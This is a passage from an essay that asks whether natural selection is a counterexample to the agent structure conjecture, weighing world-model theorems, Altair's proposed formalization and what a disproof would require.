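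A more serious difficulty is that the theorem requires an agent that accepts goals as inputs, and a lineage has no such input. A breeder comes closest to supplying goals, for example by selecting dogs for short legs and later for long ones. But the breeder does this by changing which dogs reproduce, so every new goal is also a new environment, whereas the theorem keeps the environment the same for all goals. Timing is also a problem, because the robot's first move reveals what it knows before it has tried the ramp, while a lineage of dogs would arrive at long legs only after generations of trial.

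Richens and colleagues also prove that agents which pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Even if an agent is perfect at such goals, no procedure can recover any of the environment's probabilities from its choices. Selection differs from these agents because they take goals as inputs, but it is similarly short-sighted. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that evolution has a world model.

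Even if a lineage met all the conditions, the theorem would show only that its policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses the model to plan, and Wentworth doesn't think results about behaviour alone are enough. Both are more critical of the older good regulator theorem (1970), which supposedly shows that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random. A controller that always did the same thing could therefore count as a model, as could a lineage that built the same body in every environment.

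*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may act at random and see only part of their environment. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for each either-or question would reveal nothing. For agents that see their whole environment and never act at random, Cifuentes also recovers a world model from simpler goals, each with only two sequences of steps that count as success.

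Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the result implies that even an agent that can see nothing must encode the environment's probabilities. Since the goals have no deadline, this agent can make an informed first choice and then move at random until it happens to succeed, perhaps without knowing that it has. Most of its behaviour therefore resembles blind mutation, and all the evidence of a model comes from the first choice. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if delay were a disadvantage, as it usually is for living things.

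Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers agents that see only part of their environment, but it assumes that somebody can return the system to an earlier state and question it again. Biologists can do something similar with frozen bacteria, but they still couldn't give the bacteria a goal.

Another result needs only one goal, which brings it closer to natural selection. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that learning which policy is best in an unknown environment gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about that environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of possible actions in each. This holds whatever the reward depends on, as long as some states are more rewarding than others.

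With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. If we start out knowing nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives us 20 bits of information. Describing the environment takes far more bits, since it has 360 independent probabilities.

But writing down one of four actions for each of ten states also takes exactly 20 bits. A bare list of responses can therefore carry all of this information, and Harwood and colleagues don't claim that an agent's model takes any particular form. A well-adapted lineage can likewise carry information about its environment without the structure Wentworth is looking for. The exact figure wouldn't apply to the lineage, because selection doesn't guarantee the best policy.

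### How robustly does evolution steer?

If natural selection lacks agent-like structure, it counts against the original conjecture only if it also steers robustly. Whether it does depends on which outcome we consider. The beavers' meadows are a fairly narrow target, and the lineage reached it in a place its ancestors had never seen. But the beavers needed streams to dam and would have died in a desert. Influenza viruses keep getting past vaccines, but smallpox didn't, and people wiped it out. The virus in the macaque got past one drug, but two drugs at once would probably have stopped it.

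Evolution looks more robust if we take its target to be the survival of any life at all, since life has lasted for more than three billion years, through ice ages and asteroid impacts. But that target is extremely broad, because there are vastly many ways for the earth to have something alive on it. The conjecture is about systems that steer the world into a small portion of its possible states, and lineages often miss narrow targets.

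This seems to be the best defence of the original conjecture, which allows for exceptions among weaker systems. It helps the longer version less, because that version is about agent-like behaviour in general. If a bacterium's modest ability to find food counts as agent-like, the longer version still requires agent-like structure in the bacterium or its history.

### Where would evolution fit in a formal theory?

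Settling these questions exactly requires a precise statement of the conjecture. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* outlines how to get one. It divides the world into a policy and an environment. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and then the environment changes and produces the next observation. We would run many policies in many environments, score the policies by what happens to the environment, discard those that do badly, and ask how much agent-like structure the rest have. Altair hopes for a formula that would calculate the minimum amount of structure from a policy's score, running time and description length.

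The length of the policy's description matters because a look-up table could otherwise score well. A table for 20 yes-or-no observations needs a row for every possible series of up to 20 observations, about 2.1 million rows, and each further observation doubles the number. A limit on length would exclude such tables, provided it wasn't so strict that it excluded agents too. The environments also have to vary, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would always succeed, though it would hardly be an agent.

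A bacterium would pass the first of these filters. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA letters, which can hold about 9 million bits. Even if the genome held nothing but a table of yes-or-no responses, it could only cover every series of up to 22 yes-or-no observations. The bacterium must therefore rely on shorter rules. But its ancestors lived in a limited range of environments, where rules as simple as following a wall may have been enough.

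Natural selection itself is harder to place in Altair's setup. We could treat the gene pool as the policy's memory, the bodies it produces as its actions, and the number of young each body leaves as its observations, with one generation per step. But the genes are inside the bodies, so a cheetah that kills a gazelle removes part of the policy's memory, whereas Altair's environment can affect a policy only by sending it observations. The score also depends only on the environment, so the gazelles' survival couldn't count towards it if they belonged to the policy.

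Altair acknowledges that the set-up leaves out embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it acts on. People are embedded too, so being embedded isn't a reason to deny that evolution is an agent. But separating a person from the world is a reasonable approximation, because a person usually receives information and acts on it without losing part of their memory.

The more obvious counterpart to natural selection in Altair's scheme is the step that discards policies. Selection tests organisms in whatever environments exist and removes those that do badly. A filter like this doesn't need a world model, so the better question may be whether the organisms that survive it are likely to have one.

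Richens and colleagues suggest that some animals would need world models if they had to manage tasks with several stages at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death. Selection could favour animals with such models without predicting anything itself. It has certainly produced people, who have models, make plans and steer far more robustly than bacteria do. This fits the original conjecture well, but it remains a problem for the longer version, because human planning would trace back to a process that doesn't plan.

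### What a disproof would take

Wentworth told Flint that a single system that steered without a model or planning could in principle disprove the conjecture, but might only show that the conjecture was incompletely stated. Another commenter's example, a black hole, illustrates the second possibility. It pulls in distant matter and packs it into a small space without a model or search. But it does the same thing wherever it is, so we could exclude it by requiring a system's actions to suit its starting situation, as Jermyn proposed for the nuclear bomb.

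Wentworth also argues that a disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof. Somebody proving the conjecture can use any mathematical description that plausibly fits the real world, but somebody disproving it has to show that it fails under all of them, because it might fail under one and hold under another. Gödel's incompleteness theorem has roughly this kind of generality, since Gödel stated it for one system of arithmetic but the proof carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

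Wentworth expects many attempted disproofs to treat agents or environments as arbitrary programs, about which almost nothing is provable in general. Real environments are much more orderly. For example, influences travel at a finite speed, and the laws of physics are the same in different places. A disproof would have to work in a world with this structure.

Natural selection meets part of this standard easily, because it exists in the real world and not only in mathematics. But a defender of the conjecture can still exclude it by adding a condition, such as a minimum degree of robustness or a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Such conditions are reasonable if they also exclude things that nobody would expect to have a model. If people add a new one for every apparent counterexample, the conjecture will become impossible to refute. Garrabrant recognised that we could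 make the conjecture true by definition, by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only agent-like structure can produce, and mostly doubted that any definitions would make it both true and useful.

Dovetail, a research group working on the problem, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The 2026 theorems make progress on one part of it, the information a capable agent must carry, but they don't show how the agent organises that information.

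Flint suggested a theorem directly about organisation, that the most computationally efficient way to steer keeps modelling and planning separate. Evolution wouldn't be a counterexample to such a theorem, because it is far from efficient when each trial takes a whole lifetime.
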